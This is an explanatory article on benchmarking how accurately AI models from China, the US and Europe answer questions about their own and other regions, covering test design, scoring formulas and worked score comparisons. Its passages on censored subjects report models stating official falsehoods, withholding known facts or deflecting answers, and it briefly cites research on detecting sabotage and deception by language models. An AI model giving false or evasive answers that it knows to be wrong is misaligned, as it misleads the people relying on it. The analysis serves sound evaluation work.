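# Comparing how reliably AI models from different countries answer questions about their own and other regions

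## What is compared when models from different countries are tested on regional facts

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, come mostly from companies in the United States and China, with a smaller number from Europe. Many people now use them to look up facts about laws, dates, dishes and past politicians, and many of their questions concern a single country. Researchers have therefore begun to test whether a model is more accurate about its developer's home region than models from elsewhere are. A Chinese company's models might be more accurate about China because the company has Chinese staff, Chinese customers and plenty of Chinese text. But the Chinese government restricts what the company may publish about China, so its models may not have this advantage.

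Questions about a region can involve people who are little known elsewhere, or people who are widely known but whom some models censor. Zhou Youde governed several provinces early in the Qing dynasty (1644–1912) and helped to repeal the Great Evacuation edict, which had cleared people from the southern coast. After he died in 1680, people worshipped him at shrines across China, according to an English biography among the search results in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026). Few people outside China have heard of him. Liu Xiaobo, a writer and critic of the Communist Party, won the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, and newspapers around the world covered it. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage and deception by language models, lists Liu among the topics that models aligned with the Chinese state often censor as a result of their training.

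A Chinese model and an American one would probably fail on questions about these two men for different reasons. The American model may have been trained on too little text about Zhou. The Chinese model was very likely trained on enough about Liu, but it may still decline to answer, leave out the prize or give a false account.

A single accuracy score for "questions about China" combines the two problems in proportions that depend on which questions the tester chooses. In an invented example, a Chinese model gets 80% of ordinary questions and 20% of censored ones right, while an American model gets 60% and 90%. On a test with 90 ordinary questions and 10 censored ones, the Chinese model scores 74 and the American model 63. On a test with 50 of each, the same models score 50 and 75.

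### How a fact gets into a model, and what can keep it from coming out

A model learns most of its facts in pretraining, when the developer adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make it better at predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. If thousands of pages mention that China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, the model becomes more likely to end such a sentence with "2001". It may learn nothing usable about a magistrate who is mentioned only in a single county history.

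The developer then post-trains the model, training it further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers. This turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training also determines which subjects the model declines to discuss, and it can make the model less accurate on harmless ones. He, Li and colleagues (2025) used *Chinese SimpleQA*, a set of 3,000 short factual questions in Chinese, to compare ten Chinese models before and after post-training. Most did worse afterwards, and the score of Baichuan2-7B, a small model from the Beijing company Baichuan, fell from 26.3 to 14.0. Only the models without post-training were given a few sample questions and answers first, so post-training may not account for the whole drop.

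The effect is more deliberate on restricted subjects, where a state suppresses information or permits only its own account. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, found that Qwen3 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, often state falsehoods about the Tiananmen protests or the Falun Gong movement but sometimes answer the same questions correctly. The models' parameters contain the facts, but training has made the models less likely to state them.

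The company that runs an app or online service can add a service filter outside the model, which blocks a question or replaces a finished answer. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models assist with information operations, distinguishes this censorship by the provider from refusal by the model. If a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters, a tester can run it without the company's service filter, but the effects of post-training remain in the parameters.

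These comparisons concern answers from memory. Many chatbots can also search the web before they reply, in which case a test also measures the search engine and the pages it returns. SimpleQA, the English-language test on which Chinese SimpleQA builds, measures only knowledge acquired in training, according to the news site The Decoder. Search can greatly narrow the differences between models. When He and colleagues gave models Google results, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 59.7 to 81.8, and that of Qwen2.5-3B, a very small Alibaba model, rose from 17.3 to 72.5. A test with search switched on is therefore a rather poor measure of which model has learned more of a country's history.

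### What "a Chinese model" runs together

The phrase "a Chinese model" combines four facts about a test that can vary separately: who built the model, what text it was trained on, which language the tester used, and which rules the developer works under.

Developer origin is the country where the organisation that built the model is based. A model from a developer in one country can be built on a model from another. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, made one model by distillation, training Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, on output from DeepSeek's own R1. Both R1 and the distilled model count as Chinese by developer origin. Casademunt and colleagues considered the distilled model for their study but dropped it because it produced falsehoods on restricted subjects at a significantly lower rate than R1. They suggest this may be because the underlying Llama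 model is uncensored.

A developer's country does not determine where its training text comes from. Chinese and American developers both train on English and Chinese web pages, and most publish little about the proportions. If a Chinese model answers questions about Qing officials better than an American one, a larger share of Chinese text in its training data is a likely cause, and an American company could in principle buy or collect the same text.

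The language of the prompt can change a model's answer. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that models deflected political requests in 23% of answers in Chinese, against 2% in English. They did not refuse outright, but pointed the user to official channels or hedged so heavily that the answer was no help. A tester who works only in English would miss most of this. Language also doesn't identify a country, so a question in Spanish about the voting age can't be answered without knowing which of some twenty countries it concerns.

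The rules a developer works under can also affect what post-training discourages and what a service filter blocks, but they don't affect whether the training text mentioned Zhou Youde. China's rules for generative AI, for instance, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in China, regardless of what text their models were trained on.

Someone who asks DeepSeek's app about China in Chinese, then asks ChatGPT the same questions in English, has changed all four at once. Even with the other three held steady, a higher score on China would not show a home-region advantage. A model has a home-region advantage if it does better on its own region than its general ability relative to foreign models would predict. A model that beats its rivals by ten points on everything will also beat them by ten points on its own country, without any home-region advantage.

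### Four types of regional question

Questions about a country differ in how much the answer depends on that country and in where someone could have read the answer. The clearest scheme for classifying them comes from *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), a collection of more than 220,000 multiple-choice exam questions in 91 languages.

A region-agnostic question, such as "What is the atomic number of carbon?", has the same answer everywhere. Such questions serve as a control, because a model that fails them in one language probably has trouble with the language itself.

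The right answer to a region-conditional question depends on the country. Examples include questions about speed limits, prescription rules and voting ages. A model can answer incorrectly by applying the wrong country's law.

A region-anchored question is about one region and has one fixed answer that appears in widely available sources, including English-language ones. Examples include questions about major wars, treaties and internationally known figures.

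A region-embedded question also concerns one region and has one fixed answer, but the answer is found mainly in local or native-language sources. Typical topics are folk customs, regional cooking and minor historical figures.

| Type | China | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region-conditional | How old must a citizen be to become president? 45 | The same question: 35 | The same question, for Germany: 40 |
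| Region-anchored | In which year did China join the World Trade Organization? 2001 | Who made the bull sculpture on Wall Street? Arturo Di Modica | In which year did the Berlin Wall fall? 1989 |
| Region-embedded | Which ethnic group chiefly celebrates the Xiqian Festival? The Xibe | Who is a "dingbatter" on Ocracoke Island, North Carolina? An outsider | Which figures with lassos accompany the *mamuthones* at the carnival of Mamoiada, Sardinia? The *issohadores* |

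The questions about the trade organisation, the bull and the Xibe all come from Chinese SimpleQA, so a test in Chinese can include questions that aren't about China.

Facts about minor officials are "embedded" in this sense. China's local gazetteers, which counties and prefectures compiled about themselves, record many officials. *Mining and discovering biographical information in Difangzhi with a language-model-based approach* (2015) describes a computer search of 83 gazetteer files that yielded 1,260 records. Only 562 of them fully matched the China Biographical Database, a scholarly database of about 328,000 people, on dynasty, name and style name. Extraction errors may explain some of the missing matches, but a model that has read no gazetteers is still unlikely to answer correctly about most of these people. Zhou Youde is a borderline case because an English biography of him exists.

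Romanou and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 give every question the first label that fit: region-conditional if the answer depends on the jurisdiction, region-agnostic if it is universal, region-anchored if global sources carry it, and region-embedded otherwise. Borderline cases are common. Two people who labelled a sample of 100 questions by the same definitions agreed on 76, and the model matched them on about nine in ten of those. The labels are good enough for averages over thousands of questions, such as the finding that every model tested does worse on region-embedded questions than on region-anchored ones, but too imprecise to support strong conclusions from a handful.

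The scheme also fits the United States awkwardly. It classes a fact as anchored if major English-language reference works reliably document it and as embedded if they don't, and most American local knowledge is in English. An American embedded fact therefore has to be obscure even in English, while a Chinese one may be common knowledge among a billion people. INCLUDE-2.0 can't be used to determine how well American models answer questions about their own country, because it has no English-language set and its only questions from US territory are 251 in Spanish from Puerto Rico.

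Liu Xiaobo's Nobel Peace Prize is region-anchored, since any English encyclopaedia has it. Questions about such facts separate ignorance from suppression fairly well, because lack of exposure is an unlikely explanation when a strong model misses a famous fact about its own country. Contested history is harder to classify. Romanou and colleagues treat disputed events and political positions as region-conditional because accepted answers vary between national curricula, and they warn that marking against one fixed option rewards agreement with whichever authority wrote it. A test of factual accuracy can include the year Liu won, which does not vary in that way, but should leave out whether he deserved the prize, which is a matter of judgement.

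### Marking the answers

The usual method for testing models on short factual questions comes from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), the OpenAI paper that introduced SimpleQA. Each question has one reference answer, so it must be worded carefully. The first version of *Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024), for example, rejects the question of when the Ming emperor Zhu Qizhen took the throne, because he did so twice, in 1435 and 1457. Another language model, called a judge model, compares each reply with the reference answer and gives it one of three marks.

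A reply is correct if it contains the whole reference answer and doesn't contradict it. It is incorrect if it contradicts any part of the reference answer, even with a hedge. It counts as not attempted if it lacks the full reference answer but doesn't contradict it. For example, one SimpleQA question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct. Naming Weghorst and adding that van Dijk perhaps scored too is incorrect, and advice to look it up online counts as not attempted. The judge model is fairly dependable on answers this short. Wei and colleagues read 300 marked replies and disagreed with two of the marks. They estimated the error rate of the questions and answer key at around 3%, so a difference of a point or two between models may not be meaningful.

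Let C be the number of correct answers, I the number incorrect and N the number not attempted. Three figures follow.

Overall accuracy = C / (C + I + N)

Accuracy among attempted answers = C / (C + I)

F-score = 2 × (overall accuracy × accuracy among attempted) / (overall accuracy + accuracy among attempted)

The F-score is the harmonic mean of overall accuracy and accuracy among attempted answers, an average that is closer to the smaller value. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 25 wrong and does not attempt 15, its overall accuracy is 60/100, or 0.60. Its accuracy among attempted answers is 60/85, or 0.71, and its F-score is 0.65.

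Substituting the first two formulas into the third gives F = 2C / (2C + 2I + N), where a wrong answer adds twice as much to the denominator as an unattempted one. This penalty is mild enough that an extra guess raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current score. The model in the example would gain by guessing whenever it was more than about 32% sure of an answer. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing and offer an alternative that gives one point for a correct answer, none for an unattempted one and minus p for a wrong one, with p set by how much harm an error does. The example scores 0.35 per question when p is 1 and −1.65 when p is 9.

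Published scores are not all calculated the same way. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Epoch AI tells models to guess and reports the share of correct answers on Google's revised version of the test, whereas Google's own method uses the harmonic mean. Two scores for the same model on the same questions may therefore not be comparable.

A single score does not show how many questions a model answered correctly, answered wrongly or left unattempted. In the 2024 SimpleQA results, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had similar F-scores, 9.2 and 8.6. Claude left 75% of the questions unattempted and got 19% wrong, while GPT-4o mini attempted nearly all of them and got 90.5% wrong. Users of GPT-4o mini would therefore have come away with false beliefs far more often.

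The difference between a refusal and a false answer matters more on restricted subjects, because a reader who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 such questions correctly, but one refuses the other 40 while the second gives the official falsehood each time. Both have an overall accuracy of 0.60. Accuracy among attempted answers is 1.00 for the model that refuses and 0.60 for the other. The 1.00 overstates how well the first model did, since it would get the same score by answering one question correctly and refusing 99.

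The three marks don't distinguish between different ways of not answering. A model asked which prize Liu Xiaobo won in 2010 might reply that he was a Chinese writer and literary critic. This is true but doesn't answer the question, so it is marked "not attempted", as are "I don't know", a refusal to discuss the matter and a message from a service filter. Counting only explicit refusals would miss such replies, as well as the deflections that *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* found in Chinese. *Telling FIBS* discards refusals altogether, which is reasonable for a study of deception but would be a serious mistake in a comparison of how reliably models inform people.

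## Chinese-language tests of factual accuracy

Researchers at Alibaba released Chinese SimpleQA in November 2024, shortly after OpenAI published the English SimpleQA, and presented a revised version at ACL, a conference on computational linguistics, in July 2025. Perhaps half of the questions have nothing to do with China, and the researchers also ran the finished set through a filter for sensitive content, so a model's score may not reliably measure how much it knows about China.

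### From encyclopaedia page to test question

He and colleagues began with text from sources such as Wikipedia and Baidu Baike, the online encyclopaedia of the Chinese search company Baidu. They discarded pages that contained little information or were too specific. This filtering probably removed some regional knowledge, since a page about one county magistrate could easily count as too specific.

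GPT-4o then wrote about 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from the remaining text. Each question had to ask for an objective fact with a single, unchanging answer that someone could have found by the end of 2023. "Who is the author of *Dream of the Red Chamber*?" fails because opinions on the authorship differ. An example in GPT-4o's instructions shows how these rules affect the content. A passage on China and the World Trade Organization mentions disputes over China's membership and complaints that China breaks the organization's rules, but the sample question asks only for the year China joined.

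The researchers then cut the 10,000 pairs to about 3,000:

1. They dropped about 2,840 pairs because GPT-4o judged that a question broke the rules, or because Google and Bing results contradicted the answer.
2. They dropped another 3,690 as too easy, because every model in a small panel answered them correctly.
3. Two people researched each remaining question separately, and each had to cite at least two web pages. A third person settled disagreements, and a question stayed only if the human answer matched the model's.

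The test requires each fact to appear on several web pages. This excludes facts found only in a single local gazetteer, so the test contains few of the most obscure facts about particular regions.

Dropping the easy questions makes the gaps between models look larger. GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B both sat on the panel, and on the final test they answer 59.3% and 48.4% of questions correctly, a gap of 10.9 points. By definition, both had answered all 3,690 discarded questions correctly. With those questions left in, they would have scored roughly 80% and 75%, a gap of about 5 points. (The two versions of the paper disagree about who else was on the panel. He and colleagues listed the Chinese model GLM-4-Plus in 2024 and replaced it with two small, older Chinese models in 2025, with the same number of discarded questions.)

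GPT-4o wrote the questions, helped filter them, and was one of the models tested. It also graded every model's answers, including its own, using the same three grades as SimpleQA.

The short-answer format is harder than a multiple-choice exam. A study by He and colleagues turned items from C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice test, into about 300 open-ended questions. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 66.8% for Alibaba's Qwen-Max and from 60.1% to 42.3% for GPT-4o mini. Scores from the two formats are therefore not comparable, even when the questions test the same facts.

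### How much of the test is about China

The questions fall into six topics and 99 subtopics. Adding up the published counts for the subtopics gives these totals:

| Topic | Subtopics | Questions | Sample question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Culture | 11 | 326 | Who created the "Heng method" in traditional Chinese medicine? Yan Dexin |
| Humanities | 19 | 609 | Which American psychologist proposed the "advance organizer"? David Ausubel |
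| Engineering, Technology and Applied Sciences | 18 | 481 | Which Chinese scientist first produced a genetically modified fish? Zhu Zuoyan |
| Life, Art and Culture | 20 | 601 | Which company made the cartoon *Pleasant Goat and Big Big Wolf*? Guangdong Original Power |
| Society | 16 | 453 | In which country is the city of Tlaxcala? Mexico |
| Natural Science | 15 | 530 | What is the 15th digit of pi after the decimal point? 3 |

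Chinese Culture, which makes up 11% of the test, is the only topic meant specifically to measure regional knowledge. It covers subjects such as literature, opera, calligraphy and Taoism, but has no subtopic for modern institutions. Chinese History has 48 questions, less than 2% of the total.

Natural Science and Engineering make up another third. Most of their questions are probably not specific to any region, so they test whether a model can recall general knowledge when asked in Chinese. A few do concern China, such as a question, classified as Natural Science, about which subject the code U6 stands for in the Chinese Library Classification (water transport).

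The paper by He and colleagues gives twelve example questions, two from each topic, which allow a rough estimate of how much of the test concerns China. Of the ten outside Chinese Culture, four do: the library code, the cartoon, the fish and a coming-of-age ceremony in an ancient book of rites. Chinese Culture makes up 11% of the test, so if 40% of the remaining questions also concern China, the total share is 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.40, or a little under half. Ten examples are far too few for a precise estimate, and even if the researchers had drawn them at random, the true share could be anywhere from a quarter to nearly three quarters. The questions are public, so a tester who needs the real figure can label each one by whether it concerns China.

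### The results of 2024

He and colleagues tested 41 models. The table gives F-scores for nine of them, all of which date from 2024.

| Model | Developer origin | Whole test | Chinese Culture | Natural Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | United States | 67.9 | 45.7 | 72.3 |
| Doubao-pro-32k (ByteDance) | China | 65.3 | 61.8 | 70.4 |
| GLM-4-Plus (Zhipu) | China | 60.9 | 56.5 | 62.8 |
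| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | United States | 59.7 | 39.4 | 62.0 |
| Qwen-Max (Alibaba) | China | 57.4 | 47.8 | 59.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | United States | 56.7 | 41.4 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 (DeepSeek) | China | 55.7 | 50.4 | 56.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | United States | 53.5 | 28.7 | 57.7 |
| Mixtral-8x22B (Mistral) | France | 27.6 | 10.6 | 26.9 |

OpenAI's o1-preview came first overall, but five Chinese models beat it on Chinese Culture, with Doubao ahead by 16 points. Some of GPT-4o's errors were what one would expect from limited exposure to Chinese sources. On the project's website, He and colleagues report that GPT-4o attributed the Xiqian Festival to the Yugur people instead of the Xibe, and took U6 to mean road transport. It also got the digit of pi wrong, an error unrelated to region.

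Not every Chinese model did well on Chinese Culture. Yi-Large, from the Beijing company 01.AI, scored 41.1 and Baichuan3-turbo 32.3, both below o1-preview.

With 326 questions, the margin of error on a Chinese Culture score is about 5 points either way, and Doubao's 22-point lead over GPT-4o is well outside it. Scores for single subtopics are much less certain. The margin for Chinese History, which has 48 questions, is about 14 points. The top five models in that subtopic were GPT-4 and four open-weight Chinese models, with neither Doubao nor GLM-4-Plus among them. I would not rely on that ranking, even if I were testing mainly for knowledge of history.

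The ranking also differed from the one on English SimpleQA. Among twelve models with scores on both tests, Doubao rose from 12th place to 2nd, and the other three Chinese models rose by two or three places. GPT-4 fell from 3rd to 9th, while o1-preview ranked first on both. The two tests differ in language and subject matter, so the change in ranking does not show which difference helped the Chinese models.

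### What happened to politically sensitive questions

The 2024 version of the paper does not mention a filter for sensitive content. In the 2025 version, He and colleagues describe a final step called "desensitization", in which a "safety risk model" filters the questions and answers so that they contain no "security risks". They don't define these risks or say how many questions the model removed. About 3,470 questions reached the human reviewers and about 3,000 remain, so the reviewers and the filter together removed at most about 470.

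Other questions on restricted subjects probably never reached the desensitisation step. Baidu Baike has to comply with Chinese censorship, so it has little text on these subjects from which to write questions. The rule against contentious answers and the check for contradictory search results would also remove many questions about events for which the Chinese government has its own account. A question about how many people died in the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989 would fail both. A question about which prize Liu Xiaobo won in 2010 would pass, because nobody disputes the answer. If GPT-4o wrote any questions of that sort, the desensitisation step most likely removed them.

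The test still includes political questions, with 31 under Politics, 40 under Political Science and 32 under Government. One of the printed examples asks which American city hosted the 2021 International Religious Freedom Summit (Washington). So if the filter is aimed at politics at all, it is aimed at something narrower than the whole subject.

The best clue to what Alibaba counts as a risk comes from *Chinese SafetyQA*, a related test by an overlapping team. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2024) state that they exclude "ideologically and politically related data" to prevent "social controversy and negative impacts". They had GPT-4o check each question against dozens of rules, some about ideology. The filter for Chinese SimpleQA very likely works similarly, although no published account confirms this.

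A Chinese model could therefore refuse every question about Liu Xiaobo or Tiananmen and lose few or no points on Chinese SimpleQA. A high score is evidence of accuracy on the subjects the test covers, such as festivals, cartoons and library codes, but not on those it leaves out.

If a tester added 150 questions on restricted subjects and Doubao failed every one, its share of correct answers would drop only from 61.9% to 59.0%, so restricted subjects need their own set of questions and a separate score.

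### Chinese SafetyQA: law, policy and ethics

Alibaba built Chinese SafetyQA with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The test defines "safety" to include compliance with Chinese law and social norms, as well as health and computer security. Tan and colleagues were concerned that models on the Chinese market sometimes give answers that break these rules because they lack the relevant knowledge, which could lead the government to penalize the companies responsible.

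The test has 2,000 questions, each in a short-answer and a multiple-choice form. The largest categories are technical knowledge of computer and network security (29.5%), law and regulation (27.5%), and prejudice and discrimination (22.6%). One sample question asks for the maximum penalty for making substandard goods that cause a serious accident (life imprisonment), and another for the year of China's first regulation protecting people with HIV (2006). Many of the test's questions are region-conditional, a type that Chinese SimpleQA isn't designed to cover. Others have the same answer everywhere, such as which ransomware spread through a particular Windows flaw (WannaCry).

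The answer key leans towards Chinese official sources. The starting material included the websites of the *People's Daily* and the news agency Xinhua, both party-state outlets, and the instructions for checking questions give Baidu Baike precedence over Wikipedia where the two conflict. This is harmless, and possibly an improvement, for a question about a prison term, but in a test of recent history it would limit the answer key to what Chinese censors permit.

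Official framing can also affect how a question is worded. One sample question, from the category on rumours, asks which phone brand was the subject of a 2016 "rumour" about exploding batteries. The expected answer is Samsung. Batteries in its Galaxy Note 7 did catch fire that year, and the company recalled the phone.

On law and regulation, Doubao scored 63.6 and Qwen-Max 62.9, well ahead of GPT-4o at 52.6. On technical security knowledge, GPT-4o scored 62.0 and the two Chinese models about 56. Because both categories used the same language, format and marking, this reversal is better evidence than the law scores alone that Chinese models know Chinese law relatively well. OpenAI's o1-preview led in both categories, with 69.0 and 74.1.

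Models hardly ever declined to answer. Doubao left about 1% of the questions unattempted, compared with 10% on Chinese SimpleQA. This is consistent with the test's makers having removed anything that might trigger a refusal.

*CHiSafetyBench* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024) has a similar name but tests whether models recognise risky content and refuse risky questions in Chinese. A refusal can count as a success, so a high score does not indicate factual knowledge and may even go with a habit of not answering.

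### Trick questions, news, rumours and long answers

*Evaluating Hallucinations in Chinese Large Language Models* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduces HalluQA, a set of 450 questions written to draw false answers from models. More than half are misleading. A model asked which tree grows on the moon may name the osmanthus of Chinese legend, when the correct answer is that nobody has found plants there. Another question asks whether SF Express or Dongfeng Express delivers faster, although Dongfeng is not a courier company. Such questions test whether a model accepts a false premise or a popular belief, so both local knowledge and general caution help it answer correctly.

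The other 206 questions ask for facts, such as what set off the Battle of Yiling in the third century (the death of the general Guan Yu). Cheng and colleagues kept one of these only if both ChatGPT and Puyu, a Chinese model, had answered it wrongly at least three times out of five. This is a reasonable way to make a test hard, but a poor basis for comparing countries, because it puts those two models, and probably closely related ones, at a disadvantage. Unless the answer key lists a question as unanswerable, a refusal counts as a hallucination, so an honest "I don't know" is marked the same as an invented answer. Of 24 models, 18 gave acceptable answers less than half the time.

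*UHGEval* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2023) used news articles published on leading Chinese websites between January 2015 and January 2017. Five Chinese models read the opening of each article and wrote a continuation. From the three most fluent versions, the researchers picked the one whose keywords matched the rest of the article least, which they considered most likely to contain errors. GPT-4 then marked the unsupported keywords and people checked its work, which left 5,141 flawed continuations out of 17,714 candidates.

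UHGEval measures how well models spot such errors and avoid making their own when they continue a story. It treats the article itself as the standard of truth, so it tests fidelity to the Chinese press more than knowledge about China. If a newspaper left out an official's role in an accident, a model that mentioned it could receive a lower accuracy score. Many of the details are also figures that even a well-informed reader could not recall, such as the solar capacity China added in 2014.

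CANDY tests how well models fact-check claims that circulate in Chinese. Recognising a false rumour is easier than recalling a fact unaided, and a model that labels every claim false will catch every rumour but also reject the true claims. Anyone who uses such a test for regional comparison should look at true and false claims separately and find out who decided which claims were false, because Chinese authorities sometimes call accurate reports rumours.

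All of these tests use short answers or short passages, but people often ask chatbots for several paragraphs on a person or an event. *MAD-Fact* (2025) evaluates long Chinese answers by having several models debate whether the statements in them are true. The paper argues that mainstream English datasets often overlook people, events and expressions specific to China, and that a single judge model is prone to systematic bias. Checking each statement does not catch omissions, so the tester also needs a list of facts the answer should contain.

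### Choosing a test

The Chinese Culture questions in Chinese SimpleQA are the best starting point for testing ordinary knowledge of China, with the same benchmark's science questions as a control. The law category of Chinese SafetyQA is a good addition for testing knowledge of institutions. None of these tests was designed to measure accuracy on restricted subjects.

| Test | Task | What it can show about regional knowledge | Main limit |
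|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese SimpleQA | 3,000 short questions | Recall of Chinese culture, if scored separately | Much of it is not about China; filtered for "security risks" |
| Chinese SafetyQA | 2,000 questions in two formats | Knowledge of Chinese law and regulation | Excludes politics; key favours Baidu Baike |
| HalluQA | 450 trick and knowledge questions | Resistance to Chinese myths and false premises | Selected against particular models; refusals count as errors |
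| UHGEval | 5,141 flawed news continuations | Fidelity to Chinese news reports | The article is the only standard of truth |
| CANDY | Judging claims in Chinese | Recognition of Chinese rumours | Depends on who labelled the claims |
| MAD-Fact | Checking long answers | Accuracy in longer accounts of Chinese subjects | Omissions need a separate list of expected facts |

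## Measuring whether Chinese models know China better

Once a tester has a set of questions about China, the obvious next step is to see which models score highest on it. The ranking helps someone who is choosing a model, but it mixes knowledge of China with general ability. To separate the two, the tester needs a second set of questions that aren't about China, and then subtracts one gap from the other:

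Home-region advantage = (Chinese average − foreign average, on questions about China) − (Chinese average − foreign average, on other questions)

Economists call this calculation a difference in differences. If Chinese models lead by 10 points on questions about China and trail by 5 on everything else, their advantage is 15 points. A group can have an advantage even if it trails on both sets of questions, as long as it trails by less on questions about its own country.

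### A worked example

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's V4 models, compares six models on SimpleQA Verified, which is in English, and on Chinese SimpleQA, which can stand in for questions about China. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Developer origin | SimpleQA Verified | Chinese SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | United States | 75.6 | 85.9 |
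| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | United States | 46.2 | 76.4 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | United States | 45.3 | 76.8 |
| *American average* | | 55.7 | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | China | 57.9 | 84.4 |
| GLM-5.1 (Zhipu) | China | 38.1 | 75.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | China | 36.9 | 75.9 |
| *Chinese average* | | 44.3 | 78.4 |

The Chinese models trail by 11.4 points on the English test and by 1.3 on Chinese SimpleQA, and the difference of 10.1 points is their home-region advantage. Gemini still has the highest score on both tests. Of these six models, it would be the best choice for short factual questions in Chinese, with DeepSeek close behind.

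The 10.1-point Chinese advantage falls to 3.3 points without Gemini. Gemini beats the other two American models by about 30 points on the English test but by only 9 on the Chinese one, which makes the American group look relatively weak in Chinese.

The home-region advantage can also be negative. DeepSeek V4 Pro leads Opus by 8.0 points on the Chinese test and by 11.7 on the English one, a home-region disadvantage of 3.7 points for DeepSeek. The margin of error on a comparison of two models is about 5 points either way, so this result is compatible with no difference.

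### Ceilings and log-odds

Points are harder to gain near the top of a scale. A model that scores 46% has 54 points left to gain, while one that scores 84% has 16. When every model is close to the maximum, the gaps between them shrink, even if some know much more than others. This ceiling effect can distort the subtraction when one test is much easier than the other.

Statisticians often deal with this by comparing log-odds instead of percentages. The odds of a correct answer are the share of correct answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, while 90% has odds of 9 and log-odds of 2.2. At 99% the log-odds are 4.6, so on this scale the step from 90% to 99% is as large as the step from 50% to about 92%.

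For DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus the calculation is:

Chinese SimpleQA: ln(84.4 / 15.6) − ln(76.4 / 23.6) = 1.69 − 1.17 = 0.51 (before rounding)

SimpleQA Verified: ln(57.9 / 42.1) − ln(46.2 / 53.8) = 0.32 − (−0.15) = 0.47

Home-region advantage: 0.51 − 0.47 = 0.04

The 3.7-point disadvantage has become a very slight advantage, which is best read as zero. With all three models in each group included, the result is still positive, at 0.42.

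### Two models from the same company

A more serious problem, which log-odds don't fix, is that the same calculation gives two DeepSeek models very different home-region advantages. V4 Flash, a smaller model than V4 Pro, scores 34.1 on SimpleQA Verified and 78.9 on Chinese SimpleQA. Compared with Opus, its home-region advantage is 14.6 points, while V4 Pro's is −3.7. The two models have the same developer and learned from about the same amount of text (32 and 33 trillion tokens, or word fragments), so a sound measure should give them roughly the same advantage. The gap remains large in log-odds, at 0.65 against 0.04.

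The likely cause is size. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and Flash has 284 billion, and *DeepSeek-V4* attributes the smaller model's weaker recall to this difference. But Flash trails Pro by 23.8 points on the English test and only 5.5 on the Chinese one, perhaps because the English test, SimpleQA Verified, has more questions about rare facts. Subtracting the English score from the Chinese score will therefore tend to give any weak model a Chinese home-region advantage, wherever its developer is based. Kimi and GLM have the lowest English scores in the table, so this effect probably accounts for some of the group's 10.1 points.

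One way to avoid this problem is to compare models that do equally well on the English test. DeepSeek also ran V4 Pro at a lower reasoning effort setting, which limits how much the model reasons before answering. At that setting it scored 46.2 on SimpleQA Verified, the same as Opus, and 77.7 on Chinese SimpleQA, 1.3 points higher than Opus. With reasoning switched off, it scored 45.0 in English and 75.8 in Chinese, compared with 45.3 and 76.8 for GPT-5.4. Chance could easily produce either difference in the Chinese scores. The match is also imperfect because the American models ran at high effort settings.

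Another way is to use the American models to predict a non-Chinese model's Chinese score from its English score. Across the three in the table, each extra point on SimpleQA Verified goes with about 0.3 points on Chinese SimpleQA. The Chinese models score above this line by 2.3 points on average (4.0 for DeepSeek, 2.0 for Kimi and 0.8 for GLM). Three models are too few to fit a line reliably, especially when two of them have nearly the same scores. Still, both methods suggest that the Chinese models' advantage on Chinese SimpleQA as a whole is a few points at most, well short of 10.

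### A closer pair of tests

SimpleQA Verified and Chinese SimpleQA are an imperfect pair for other reasons. They are in different languages, so subtracting one score from the other also picks up any difference in how well models handle Chinese. Human workers wrote the English questions and, according to Epoch AI, originally chose ones that were hard for GPT-4, which may put later OpenAI models at a slight disadvantage. GPT-4o wrote the Chinese questions. The topics differ as well. Sports and music make up 22% of SimpleQA Verified, and politics another 18%.

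Two of the differences affect the result in opposite directions. Perhaps half of the questions in Chinese SimpleQA have nothing to do with China, which dilutes any advantage Chinese models have on the other half. But if many of the English questions are about the United States, American models may have a home-region advantage on that test, and the subtraction would then add that advantage to the Chinese one.

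A tester can avoid most of these problems by taking both sets of questions from Chinese SimpleQA, which keeps the language, format and judge model the same. Chinese Culture can serve as the home topic and Natural Science as the control. In the 2024 results from He and colleagues, the four Chinese models listed earlier trail the four American ones by 1.7 points on science but lead by 15.3 on culture, an advantage of about 17 points relative to science.

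This result also appears between models with similar science scores, so it doesn't depend on the Chinese models being weaker overall. GLM-4-Plus and GPT-4o were within a point of each other on science, but GLM led by 17 points on Chinese culture. DeepSeek-V2.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were just as close on science, and DeepSeek led by 22 points on culture. These gaps are the best evidence here that Chinese models of that generation knew Chinese culture better than their general ability would suggest.

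It is harder to say whether the advantage has lasted, because developers tend to publish only an overall score for Chinese SimpleQA. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), from Baidu, has a second set of paired scores, this time with the original English SimpleQA:

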